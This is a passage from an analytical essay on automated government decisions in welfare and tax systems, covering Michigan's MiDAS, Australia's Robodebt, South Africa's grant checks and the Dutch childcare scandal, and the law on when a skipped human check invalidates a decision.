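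MiDAS also averaged an employer's quarterly wage figure over the whole quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in the May 2017 batch to this practice. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. Some of the reversals therefore show only that the agency lacked evidence, not that the person had reported correctly.

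Michigan did offer appeals, but few people used them. People appealed about 5,000 of the fraud cases from this period, or about 7%, and did not appeal the other 62,784. When the agency finally reviewed the unappealed cases, it reversed about 70% of them.

An agency can gain financially by skipping checks when few people appeal. A hypothetical agency sends out 1,000 demands for $1,000 each, and half are wrong. Checking every case would cost $50,000. Each appeal costs the agency $300 and always succeeds. If 7% of the 500 wrongly accused people appeal, the agency spends $10,500 on their appeals, keeps $465,000 it was not owed, and saves the $50,000. Checking would leave the agency better off financially only if more than about 85% of the wrongly accused appealed. The example assumes that everyone who doesn't appeal pays, but in Michigan the agency often collected nothing on the penalty.

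Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that a fund holding the penalties and interest the agency collected grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature took $10 million from it to balance the state budget. When the agency had to refund $20.8 million, part of the money came from the same fund, according to *UIA to Refund $20.8M After Nearly 70% Fraud Cases Overturned* from SBAM, a small-business association. Officials had little financial reason to notice that human review was missing, though none of this proves that they left it out in order to collect penalties.

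Lawsuits slowly moved some of the burden back to the state. In January 2017, a federal judge approved an agreement that made staff review a condition of collection. It stopped all collection on the disputed findings "unless and until individually reviewed by agency staff" and confirmed in a new notice, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

The state class action, which Grant Bauserman and two others began in 2015, took much longer. The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) notes that a 2019 ruling reduced the number of people who could receive money. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that people could claim damages from the state for breaches of their constitutional right to due process if the law gave them no other remedy. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan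 Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) describes this as the first such ruling in Michigan. The parties settled for $20 million, and the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval in January 2024. The class included about 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people MiDAS had accused.

By then the same agency faced another class action, over orders to repay benefits that it had issued before deciding whether people's protests and appeals were on time. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) describes a $55 million fund for that case. *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal* (Ferguson, 2025) reports that a judge gave final approval in May 2025. Compensation that arrives a decade late probably does little to change how an agency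 handles later debts.

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* compares six American welfare systems and explains their behaviour mainly by who bears the consequences of errors. It concludes that the systems drift towards punishment when recipients bear them. Politicians can point to money saved and fraud caught, but nobody can easily count the harm that a check prevents. New York's labour department, for example, advertised more than $36 billion in "prevented fraud" but could not document the figure for state auditors.

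The comparison has two weaknesses. Its best examples of systems that stayed supportive, in Los Angeles County and Washington State, only offer extra help, so a wrong result takes nothing away from anyone. They may have stayed supportive because of the type of program, not because the consequences of errors were allocated well. A single researcher also did all the coding.

### Separate owners for law, policy and software

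In the job-seeker case, DEWR's policy team and its lawyers each assumed that the other understood the amendment. Responsibility for Robodebt was also split, with DSS in charge of the law and DHS in charge of the program, but LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports no evidence that the 2014 legal advice reached DHS when DSS received it. DSS usually shared legal advice only when asked, because it feared losing legal privilege. The Royal Commission doubted this reasoning, since the privilege belongs to the Commonwealth as a whole and one department can show advice to another without giving up the privilege.

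But this gap lasted only about two months. By late January 2015 DHS had the objection in writing, and the DHS manager who received it sent it to two colleagues marked "DO NOT FORWARD". From then on DHS knew about the problem, but the division between the departments made it easier to hide, because DSS officials could tell themselves that DHS had changed the plan, and DHS did not have to answer to the lawyers who had objected. The Royal Commission concluded that one senior DSS official had refrained from asking too closely how the scheme would work without averaging.

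Contractors can widen such gaps. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that many public bodies lack the data or staff to build predictive systems and must buy them, and that a vendor's performance figures often come from a different population or task. Buyers therefore have reason to test a system on their own cases. These problems do not explain what happened in Michigan, where private companies built the MiDAS software but the agency decided to let it issue findings on its own. The agency reversed that decision in August 2015 and was still using MiDAS in 2022, so using the software did not require that decision.

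A check can disappear even when the work isn't split up. At HMRC, a single workshop moved the payroll check. But in both the job-seeker and child benefit cases, nobody had the task of making sure that the check survived a change.

### Duties without a deadline or a penalty

DEWR's unfinished Digital Protections Framework shows how an agency can put off a legal duty for years if parliament sets no deadline. Robodebt has several examples of the same thing, some involving documents that should have stopped the scheme.

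In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave DSS a draft advice on whether averaging was lawful. The department paid the invoice but never asked the firm to finalise it, and DHS kept raising debts for more than a year. In March 2019 government lawyers advised DHS, again in draft, that a woman challenging her debt in the Federal Court had good prospects. DHS took five months to brief the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, whose opinion arrived on 24 September. The minister heard about it on 29 October. DSS, which was entitled to a copy under binding rules on legal services, received one on 7 November, more than six weeks after DHS. The government stopped relying on averaging alone later that month.

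The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months of receiving it or record why they decided not to. It also recommended attaching any legal advice about the need for new legislation to a budget proposal. A deadline for drafts makes delay visible, but a department could miss it and keep its program running. The budget rule could block proposals that lack the advice if somebody sends them back. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process.

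Personal penalties have been weak too. The anti-corruption commission investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not. It referred neither of the two for prosecution, because their key admissions to the commission could not be used in a criminal trial.

Much the same happened in New York. State auditors made strong findings about the fraud detection system but could not enforce them, and a bill to address the problem passed one chamber of the legislature but never got a vote in the other, according to *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*.

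The lack of a deadline or penalty cannot fully explain the delays, because it doesn't give anyone a reason to want them. Fear of bad news is a plausible reason in Robodebt, while DEWR said it was waiting for the government-wide rules. In each case, the agency lost nothing by delaying, and its programs kept running in the meantime.

### Procedures for show

A less flattering theory is that some procedures exist mainly to satisfy outsiders. In their 1977 paper *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their offices, plans and procedures because society expects them to, and that conforming brings legitimacy and funding whether or not it improves the work. Following every expected procedure to the letter would often interfere with the work, so organisations separate their formal procedures from what they do in practice,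 which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. In one of their examples, schools carefully certify teachers and classify pupils but rarely inspect what happens in the classroom. Decoupling lasts because insiders avoid close inspection and everyone assumes that others are acting in good faith.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, developed a related idea by studying how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The act banned discrimination but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Many created equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Some of these changed how employers hired and promoted people. Others were symbolic compliance, meaning that they visibly acknowledged the law but let management carry on as before. Edelman later argued, in *Working Law* (2016) and other work, that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence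 of fair treatment without asking whether they worked, and that employers thereby helped define what the law required of them.

Decoupling can look just like incompetence from outside, since in both cases a manual describes a check that nobody does. The two should differ in how the agency responds to signs that the check is failing. An agency that has made a mistake should want to know how often the check fails, and should repair it after finding out. If the check is for show, we would expect the agency to avoid measuring it, leave damaging reports unfinished, and respond to criticism by changing the visible procedure but not the underlying work. Direct evidence that officials knew the check was for show would be stronger still, but the theory doesn't require it, since Meyer and Rowan's organisations are full of people who sincerely believe in their procedures.

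Robodebt meets most of these tests from 2017 onwards. A 2004 protocol between DHS and the tax office required staff to review mismatches by hand and to destroy data they no longer needed. Under the scheme, DHS had stopped the manual reviews and had kept old data to pursue 860,000 mismatches. DHS noticed the protocol was out of date only when journalists asked for a copy, and then issued a new one. In February 2017 it renamed the scheme and added a manual step before staff could use averaging. The Royal Commission accepted that the changes were partly a real attempt to improve the system, but found they were also meant to repair its public image. Over the next three financial years, DHS still used averaging for between 52% and 66% of the debts it calculated.

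DHS also commissioned a report from the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers. The Royal Commission found that when the report was nearly finished, the department's secretary decided it should not be delivered.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 investigation closely resembled what Edelman described. DSS at first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then handed it over with the false explanation that DHS had since adjusted the scheme. The secretary of DSS, who did not know about the advice and had not asked, signed a letter saying that the scheme complied with the law. The Ombudsman gave that assurance considerable weight and published the letter with the report. Both departments then cited the report as evidence that the scheme was lawful. Decoupling explains why everyone took comfort in these circular assurances, but withholding the advice was deception, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission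 found that a senior DSS official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

The theory has much less support elsewhere. Michigan's appeals may have been a formality for many people, but the state did little to present MiDAS as subject to human review. HMRC restored its payroll check within weeks of noticing the trouble, which is consistent with an honest mistake. DEWR is harder to classify. It ran extensive quality checks but apparently never checked the statute, like a school system that certifies teachers but doesn't inspect their classrooms. But nothing in the Ombudsman's account suggests that anyone in the department knew about the error before the lawyers raised it.

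### The agencies' case for leaving checks optional

Agencies have reasonable grounds for not making every check compulsory. Guidance lets staff use judgement, and a check that is vital in one case can be pointless in another. Before Robodebt, for example, an official who could see that someone had held one job at a steady wage could average the year's income, with that person's agreement, and spare both of them a search for old payslips. Always requiring fortnightly payslips would have slowed such cases without making them more accurate.

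Agencies also have a duty to recover money. Michigan's auditor had criticised the agency for neglecting fraud penalties for more than three years, and many of the people MiDAS wrongly labelled as fraudsters had in fact been overpaid. An agency that investigated every mismatch equally thoroughly would have fewer staff for serious cases.

These arguments depend on somebody using the judgement. When DHS extended averaging to hundreds of thousands of mismatches, it kept the flexible rule but removed the official who had made it safe. Michigan's agency later reversed 44% of the findings that had gone to an investigator and 85% of those that had not, which suggests that even imperfect human review helped. The comparison is rough, because the cases the computer referred to investigators may have differed from the rest.

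An agency must also recognise who is at risk before it can match the check to the risk. DHS offered help from staff to people whose records carried a current "vulnerability indicator". It excluded the indicators for released prisoners and for people with heavy caring duties, and for at least part of the scheme it ignored expired indicators. It had known since September 2015 that one man had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts, but his record had no indicator. He later died by suicide. The Royal Commission recommended that these indicators no longer expire automatically, and that staff speak to the person before removing one.

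An optional check is easiest to defend when an official decides case by case to skip it, records why, and can expect someone to review the pattern of skipped checks later. All four programs instead dropped the check for whole groups of people at once.

### Which explanations the cases support

How long each failure lasted helps to separate the explanations. HMRC acted within weeks of noticing trouble. DEWR took almost ten months after its first warning, with very little money at stake, so savings cannot be the general reason why agencies are slow to restore a check. Robodebt continued for five years after the first legal advice against it, with billions of dollars in the budget depending on it. Savings explain well why officials there resisted correction so stubbornly, and decoupling helps to explain how they kept outsiders satisfied. The division between law, policy and software best explains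 the job-seeker cancellations, but in Robodebt it was mostly a convenience for people who already knew about the legal problem.

In all four programs, the people affected bore the immediate harm from a mistake, and the decision could take effect without the check. Neither condition gives anyone a motive, but together they allow quite different motives, or none, to produce the same result.

This is a reason to be cautious about reforms that focus on officials' behaviour. Terry Carney, a law professor who criticised Robodebt in a decision he made as a tribunal member, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the stronger structural causes of harm. Tribunal members had been setting aside debts based on averaged income since 2016, and one ruled in March 2017 that averaging was an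 insufficient basis for a debt. DHS did not appeal and went on averaging everyone else's income. By contrast, the Michigan agreement of January 2017 stopped collection in every disputed case until a staff member had reviewed it, regardless of why the agency had left out that review.

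## When does a missed check make a decision invalid?

Few statutes state the consequence of a skipped check as clearly as the Michigan agreement did. A typical statute requires an official to send a notice, consult someone or meet a deadline before deciding, but leaves open whether the decision is still valid if the official doesn't. Courts have to settle that question, and they often let the decision stand.

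### Unlawful but still valid

Australia's leading case is the High Court's *Project Blue Sky v Australian Broadcasting Authority* (1998). The broadcasting regulator had set a quota reserving at least half of television time between 6 am and midnight for Australian programs. Australia had agreed to give New Zealand programs equal treatment, and the broadcasting Act required the regulator to act consistently with such agreements, so the quota breached the Act.

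Courts used to sort requirements into "mandatory" ones, whose breach made a decision void, and "directory" ones, whose breach did not. Four judges, in a joint judgment, found these labels unhelpful because a court could choose between them only after deciding whether the breach made the decision void. They asked instead whether parliament had intended a breach to invalidate the decision. A court considers the wording of the requirement, the subject and aims of the statute, and what would follow if every decision made in breach were void. The judges conceded that the answer is often "a contestable judgment" and that no factor outranks the others.

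The judges declared the quota unlawful but not invalid. The requirement governed how the regulator used a power it already had, rather than setting a precondition for having it. Parts of the requirement concerned general policy, on which people could reasonably disagree. The judges also worried that broadcasters who had relied on the regulator's decisions could lose a licence because a court later found a treaty breach. Someone with a sufficient interest can still get an injunction against further action on an unlawful decision, but what the agency has already done keeps its legal force.

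British courts use a similar test. In *R v Soneji*, according to the Law Gazette, a court had made confiscation orders against two offenders more than six months after their convictions, past the statutory limit. The Court of Appeal quashed the orders, but the House of Lords restored them in 2005. Lord Steyn said judges should ask "whether Parliament can fairly be taken to have intended total invalidity", and St John's Chambers' *A decision of consequence* confirms that this is still the starting point.

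In *A1 Properties (Sunderland) Ltd v Tudor Studios RTM Company Ltd* (2024), the UK Supreme Court gave more weight to the facts of each case. A company formed by investors in a block of student flats wanted to take over the block's management, but failed to notify the landlord of the communal areas. The judges considered what the notice was for and whether its absence had caused anyone prejudice or injustice. They held that the omission made the transfer voidable, meaning valid until the person who should have received the notice has it set aside. A tribunal had already examined and approved the transfer, so the landlord had lost only a "valueless opportunity to make a hopeless objection". The judges added that parliament usually intends people to have a fair chance to object before they lose property or contractual rights.

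It is hard to predict how judges will apply this test. In vLex's *R v Layden*, the court formally put the charge to the defendant ("arraigned" him) for a retrial after a two-month limit had passed. The Court of Appeal held the whole retrial invalid, but on a further appeal other judges applied the same test and held it valid. The effect of a defective notice is also uncertain. In Estates Gazette's *London & Clydeside Estates Ltd v Aberdeen City Council and another*, a planning certificate failed to mention the recipient's right of appeal. The omission invalidated the certificate, but the judges refused to treat it as if it had never been issued.

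These tests would not have helped the British families, because no statute required HMRC's payroll check. They favour the Australian job seekers, because weighing whether to cancel was part of the power to cancel. The Digital Protections Framework is a weaker basis for a challenge, even once the Secretary makes it, because duties about fairness and transparency resemble the policy-like obligations in *Project Blue Sky*. A penalty that breached such duties would probably still be valid.

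An agency that has made the same mistake 100,000 times might also argue that invalidity would cause chaos. That argument should carry less weight in benefits cases than in *Project Blue Sky*, where invalidity would have inconvenienced members of the public who had trusted the regulator. People whose benefits are wrongly cancelled do not make plans in reliance on the cancellation.

### How a statute can settle the question

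Perram (2012), an Australian federal judge, calls the search for parliament's intention a fiction in the speech *Project Blue Sky*, because parliament has usually not considered whether a missed check should invalidate a decision. Perram would have courts ask whether the agency acted lawfully and, if it did not, decide openly what should follow. Courts could then consider how serious the breach was, which the official test logically does not allow. This approach is more candid about what judges do, but it would not make outcomes easier for agencies or claimants to predict.

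A legislature can avoid the problem by stating the consequence of a missed step itself. Perram gives the example of a company law provision under which an application "may only be made within 21 days". The High Court read those words as an essential condition, so a late application has no legal force. A legislature can also protect decisions from procedural errors. Australian tax law has a clause that does this for assessments, and the High Court has relied on it to uphold one. A drafter who wants a structural safeguard should therefore write that no payment may stop until an official has done the check. If the law only tells the official to do the check, judges will have to decide whether missing it makes the decision invalid.

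### Mistakes that made no difference

A court may let a decision stand despite a serious breach if the person challenging it would have lost anyway. Since 2018, Australia's High Court has generally required an error to be material, meaning that the decision could realistically have been different without it. The court stressed in *LPDT v Minister for Immigration* (2024) that this threshold is not demanding. The rule in England and Wales is harsher on challengers. Since 2015, the High Court there has had to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would not have been substantially different, unless there is an exceptional public interest. American courts reviewing federal agencies take account of "prejudicial error", and the challenger usually has to show that the error caused harm.

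These rules make sense when a clerk has put the wrong date on a letter, but they cause more trouble when an agency has skipped a judgement in hundreds of cases. If a program used the wrong income limit, someone can rerun it with the right one and see whose result changes. A rerun can't show how an official would have used a discretion that nobody exercised. DEWR's compensation scheme ran into this problem where the files held too little information. Under an English-style rule, an agency would gain some advantage from having kept poor records if a judge thought the same result highly likely. The Australian threshold is safer for claimants because a realistic possibility of a different result is enough.

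### A hearing before the payment stops

Tests of validity apply after the decision. American constitutional law developed a different protection, which concerns the order of events.

In the late 1960s, New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice before ending their payments. They could object in writing, but they couldn't appear in person before an independent official until the money had stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held five to three that this violated due process. An eligible person who loses welfare may have nothing to live on while waiting for a hearing, and the search for food and rent money makes it harder to fight the decision. The court therefore required a hearing before payments ended. Recipients must get adequate notice of the reasons and be able to speak, present evidence, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial person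 must decide based on the evidence at the hearing and explain the result.

The judges considered written objections inadequate because many recipients could not write effectively and because recipients could not adapt a letter to whatever turned out to matter to the decision-maker. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, predicted that governments would become slower to start payments if they could not stop them quickly.

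Medicaid rules apply *Goldberg* through specific deadlines. A state must generally send notice at least ten days before it ends someone's coverage. If the person requests a hearing before the coverage ends, the state usually has to continue it until the hearing is decided. Continued coverage is a safe default, meaning the condition that stays in place while a check is missing. But it protects only people who receive the notice and respond in time, and the state may try to recover the cost of that coverage from people who lose their hearings.

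Six years later, the court declined to extend *Goldberg* to disability insurance. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the government had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments on the basis of a questionnaire and medical reports, with a hearing available only afterwards. The court upheld this and set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires:

- the private interest at stake
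- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an additional or different safeguard would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of that safeguard

*Mathews* did not overrule *Goldberg*, and welfare recipients kept their prior hearing. The majority thought disability insurance was different because eligibility did not depend on poverty and the decision rested largely on doctors' reports, which they considered more reliable than the testimony common in welfare disputes. Justice William Brennan, however, noted in dissent that after the payments stopped, the Eldridge family lost their home and furniture and had to sleep in one bed.

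The case of the man with the bakery wages in the first section shows how the balance might work for an automated suspension. Suppose he receives 200 a week and an appeal takes eight weeks.

His private interest is strong, because he has little other income. The risk of error is also considerable, since the wage file may have the wrong man or combine two months' pay. In the British travel-data rollout, the payroll check eventually cleared 22% of the matches, which gives some idea of what an extra check could achieve. If the same share held for 100 matches like this one, 22 people would each lose 1,600 while they appealed, or 35,200 in total. If the agency instead paid everyone for two more weeks while they answered a letter, it would spend 31,200 on the 78 who were not cleared, before recovering anything. Phoning the employers first, at 20 a call, would cost 2,000.

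A court would probably find the phone call easy to justify. The two weeks' notice is a closer question on money alone, but back pay after eight weeks doesn't undo an eviction, and that should decide the question in favour of notice. An oral hearing in all 100 cases would be harder to defend because a payslip could resolve most of them. The figures are invented, but the result in real cases also depends on which additional safeguard the claimant proposes.

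A court can also easily underestimate the risk of error if it treats every decision that wasn't appealed as correct. In *Mathews*, the parties' figures for how often officials reversed disability decisions ranged from 58.6% of certain appealed decisions to 3.3% overall. In Michigan, only about 7% of people appealed, so the overall rate of successful appeals would have made MiDAS look remarkably accurate.

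### The American rule on unverified matches

Congress has written a more specific rule for data matching. Under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, at 5 U.S.C. 552a(p), before an agency suspends, reduces or ends a federal benefit, or takes other adverse action, because of a match, it must independently verify the information, send the person its findings, explain how to contest them, and wait for the reply period to end. That period is 30 days unless the program sets its own.

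Verification means investigating and confirming the specific facts the agency relies on. Where relevant, these include the amount of income or property, whether the person actually had access to it for their own use, and when they had it. A scheme like Robodebt could hardly satisfy the last requirement, because averaging relies on an assumption about when the person earned the money.

The Act is a good model because it prohibits the adverse action "until" the check is done. It also bars an agency from supplying records for a match if the agency has reason to believe that the receiving agency is ignoring these rules. Future matches can therefore be stopped even if no injured person sues.

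The Act has substantial exceptions, though. An agency can skip independent verification if its Data Integrity Board, a panel of its own senior officials, finds a high degree of confidence in the accuracy of the data. This exception applies only to information about identity and the amount of federal benefits paid by the agency that supplies it. Any agency can act sooner if waiting might threaten public health or safety. The Act's definition of a matching program also excludes some tax matches, certain law enforcement investigations and purely statistical work. The Act also doesn't cover comparisons between two sets of state records, or people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents.

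Individuals have little power to enforce the Act. They can get damages only if the agency's violation was intentional or wilful, which excludes most of the confusion described in earlier sections. They may still have a constitutional due process claim. The prohibition makes it very clear when an agency may act, but the remedy for an unintentional, unlawful suspension is much less certain.

### The French rule on undisclosed algorithms

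In France, omitting a required statement can make a decision invalid. Since a 2016 law on digital government, an individual administrative decision based on algorithmic processing must say so explicitly. On request, the agency must explain the rules of the processing and how it applied them. Ferrari Zumbini's comparative study, *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, describes this as a "right to understand" and notes that French courts have refused to let trade secrets override it when an algorithm affects individual rights.

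A French law of 20 June 2018 added a penalty for failing to disclose the use of an algorithm. What is now article 47 of the French data protection act allows fully automated administrative decisions under certain conditions, as an exception to the general European restriction on them. Each such decision must state explicitly that an algorithm was used, on pain of nullity (*à peine de nullité*). The penalty took effect on 1 July 2020. If a computer refuses a housing grant and the letter doesn't mention the algorithm, the refusal can be annulled even if the applicant was plainly ineligible. The text leaves French courts much less room than British courts have to ask whether the omission mattered.

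The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, upheld the provision on 12 June 2018 in decision 2018-765 DC. It relied on several safeguards in the law. The agency must be able to explain the processing in detail and in a form the person can understand, and it may not rely on the algorithm alone when deciding an administrative appeal. The council also ruled out fully automated decisions by systems that can revise their own rules without the agency's control and approval.

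The French rule has a narrower effect than the American one. A program can include the required statement in every letter and still use the wrong wage data. Only fully automated decisions can be void under the rule, so it would not apply where an official suspends a payment by hand after a computer match, as HMRC's staff did. A person whose letter does not mention an algorithm may also have no reason to suspect that one was used or that the decision is void. The rule works best as an incentive for agencies to put the statement in their templates, because one omission could endanger every decision sent on that template.

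### When nobody made the decision

All these rules assume that a decision was made. *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian case, shows that this can be in doubt when a computer writes a letter that appears to announce one.

Pintarich owed the tax office a large sum plus interest. The tax office sent him a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which included the estimated interest, and he paid it. The tax office later said he still owed interest. An official had entered information into a system that produced the letter from a template, but had not decided to waive the interest.

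Two of the three judges on the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They reasoned that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The letter expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to change as agencies let machines do some or all of the deciding, and that people should be able to rely on an official letter that looks like a decision.

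The majority's approach protects an agency from being bound by a clerical accident. But Pintarich had no way of knowing what had happened inside the tax office. The same reasoning could also make adverse letters hard to appeal, because most appeals begin with a decision, although an agency that never made one should have nothing to enforce.

Some statutes avoid this problem with a deeming clause, which treats a program's output as an official's decision. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act lets the Secretary of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and each result "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". This gives the recipient a decision to appeal and an official to hold responsible. But the clause does not replace any thinking that the law requires, which is why the job-seeker cancellations were unlawful despite it.

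Australia's Migration Act also lets the minister replace a program's decision with one more favourable to the applicant if the program did not function correctly. That is useful for a software fault, but it would suit the job-seeker case poorly because that program did what its specification required. Since 2017, Germany has limited the problem in advance by allowing fully automated decisions only where the official has no discretion, as Ferrari Zumbini explains.

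### South Africa's automated grant checks

A court can also strike down the rule that authorises a defective check, which helps everyone subject to the rule. A South African court did this in January 2025.

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month to adults whose monthly income is R624 or less. In *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court of South Africa describes how the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks applicants against their bank accounts and government databases, including tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records. This is data matching with a fixed cut-off, although some commentary on the case calls it AI. A think tank and a campaign group, #PayTheGrants, brought the case.

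Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. People stayed listed long after losing a job or finishing a course, and SASSA rejected them without finding out whether the entry was correct or why they were listed. The judge, Leonard Twala, called it "absurd" to expect applicants to keep the government's own databases up to date.

The bank check had a different defect: it counted every deposit as income. If a woman's brother sent her R700 to buy medicine for their mother, the program would treat her as having R700 to live on and refuse her the grant for that month. An American agency using a covered match would have to verify whether she had the money for her own use.

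Twala held that income means money received regularly from work, business or investments, and that financial support means regular payments the person has a legal right to. He declared the regulations authorising the database and bank checks unconstitutional and invalid. He also found that the government had used such barriers to keep down the number of recipients and save money. The government had estimated that more than 18 million people were eligible but budgeted for about 10.5 million.

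Estimates of wrongful refusals are uncertain. The groups cited a 2021 report by university researchers and a Treasury team that suggested a false rejection rate of 35%, or 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. The report inferred this from unemployment data one to two years old and a high turnover of jobs, not from a count of wrong refusals. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at the 2026 court appeal, the groups put the database error rate at 33% and said that the government rejected 99% of applicants' appeals. The 99% figure is consistent with the rules the judge had examined, under which applicants could not submit new evidence on appeal and officials looked again at the information that had produced the refusal. The government's lawyers had conceded that this procedure was too narrow, and Twala struck out the ban on new evidence as well.

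Damons (2025), in *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*, reported in March 2025 that Twala had allowed the government to appeal because the case was complex and serious. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the appeal on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that SASSA's lawyer said the online system, with about 15 million people on it, was the only practical way to process applications on this scale, and warned that human processing would cause "administrative paralysis". He also defended the bank and database checks, arguing that relief awarded monthly needs a "speedy verification process". He acknowledged that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have the information corrected.

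The size of the program is a serious difficulty. The ruling does not explain how SASSA should verify millions of incomes each month without the bank and database checks, and the Treasury is entitled to some protection against fraud. But SASSA could avoid both full automation and a human decision in every case by using the databases to flag people and checking only those flags before refusing the grant, much as the American matching rule requires.

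The appeal court had not given judgment as of 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). An appeal ordinarily suspends a South African court order, and SASSA was still checking bank accounts every month when the case was heard. Applicants were still subject to the checks nearly two years after the judge declared them invalid.

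### Appeals after the money is gone

SASSA's lawyer made the common argument that an automated check can tolerate some mistakes because people can appeal. The earlier cases show two problems with this. Few people appealed in Michigan, and in Robodebt the department accepted its losses in individual cases and continued the scheme. Twala also pointed out that even if SASSA allowed new evidence on appeal, the delay would harm someone who needed the grant to buy food.

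The Dutch childcare benefits affair is more troubling, because many parents did appeal and the courts agreed with the government. The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards their childcare costs and later checked whether they were entitled to it. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority often demanded the entire year's allowance back.

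Suppose childcare costs €10,000 for the year, the allowance covers 90%, and the mother must pay the remaining €1,000. She can prove only €800 of that payment. A proportionate calculation would give her 90% of the €9,800 in proven costs, or €8,820, so she would repay €180. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she would have to repay the full €9,000. Real demands covering several years could reach tens of thousands of euros.

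The tax authority also used a machine-learning risk score to select some applications for closer inspection, and treated citizenship as a risk factor. This affected who came under suspicion. But officials and judges required full repayment because of how they read the law, so a perfectly accurate risk score would not have changed that requirement.

For years, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld demands for full repayment. It interpreted the law as not allowing the tax authority to reduce the amount, and lower courts mostly followed that interpretation. A parent could receive a notice, appeal on time and appear before an independent judge, and still lose because the judge accepted the same harsh rule as the official.

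On 23 October 2019, the court changed its interpretation and held that the law allowed a proportionate allowance and that the authority had to weigh the consequences for the parent when recovering money. Parliament had not changed the relevant law in the meantime. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed the legislature and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. In a 2021 review of its case law, the Council of State's judicial division acknowledged that it had kept to the strict approach for too long.

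The new interpretation came too late for parents who had already lost an appeal or never filed one, because the decisions against them were legally final. These parents needed a separate political remedy. In December 2020, the government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and it has since recognised more than 40,000.

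## What do current rules require before an automated decision takes effect?

The earlier cases depended on particular statutes about benefits, tax or childcare. Several governments also have general rules for automated decisions in any government program. These rules differ in which step they require, whether the agency must finish it before the decision takes effect, what happens if the agency skips it, and who checks. Some apply to any computer program, while others apply only to artificial intelligence and so would not cover fixed-rule systems such as Robodebt.

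| Rule | Step it requires | Before the decision takes effect? | If the agency skips it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 (any program) | A legal basis for deciding without a human, plus safeguards | The legal basis, yes; a human look often only on request | Orders, compensation and sometimes fines; national law decides whether the decision stands | Data protection regulator, courts |
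| EU AI Act (AI only, from December 2027) | Rights impact assessment, logging, human oversight | Before the system's first use, but rarely before each decision | Orders and penalties | National market surveillance authority |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D (any program) | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention, a way to contest | Mostly no | Orders, fines, compensation | Information Commissioner's Office |
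| Canada, directive of 2019 (any program) | Impact assessment; a human final decision at higher impact levels | Yes | Internal government measures | The department, Treasury Board |
| US, memorandum M-25-21 (AI only) | Testing, impact assessment, oversight, appeals | Testing and assessment, yes | The agency must stop using the AI, unless it has a waiver | The agency's own chief AI officer |
| Australia, present rules | No general requirement | Varies by statute | Varies by statute | Ombudsman, courts |
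| Australia, Chaney's bill (not law) | Risk assessment, explanation, human override for high-risk uses | Risk assessment, yes | Depends on the wording of each duty | Ombudsman |

### European data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision that a computer makes alone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

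Benefits agencies mostly rely on the GDPR's exception for automated decisions authorised by law. The authorising law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but the GDPR doesn't list them, so the safeguards vary by country. In France, for example, a decision can be void if it fails to mention the algorithm, while Germany bans automating decisions that involve discretion.

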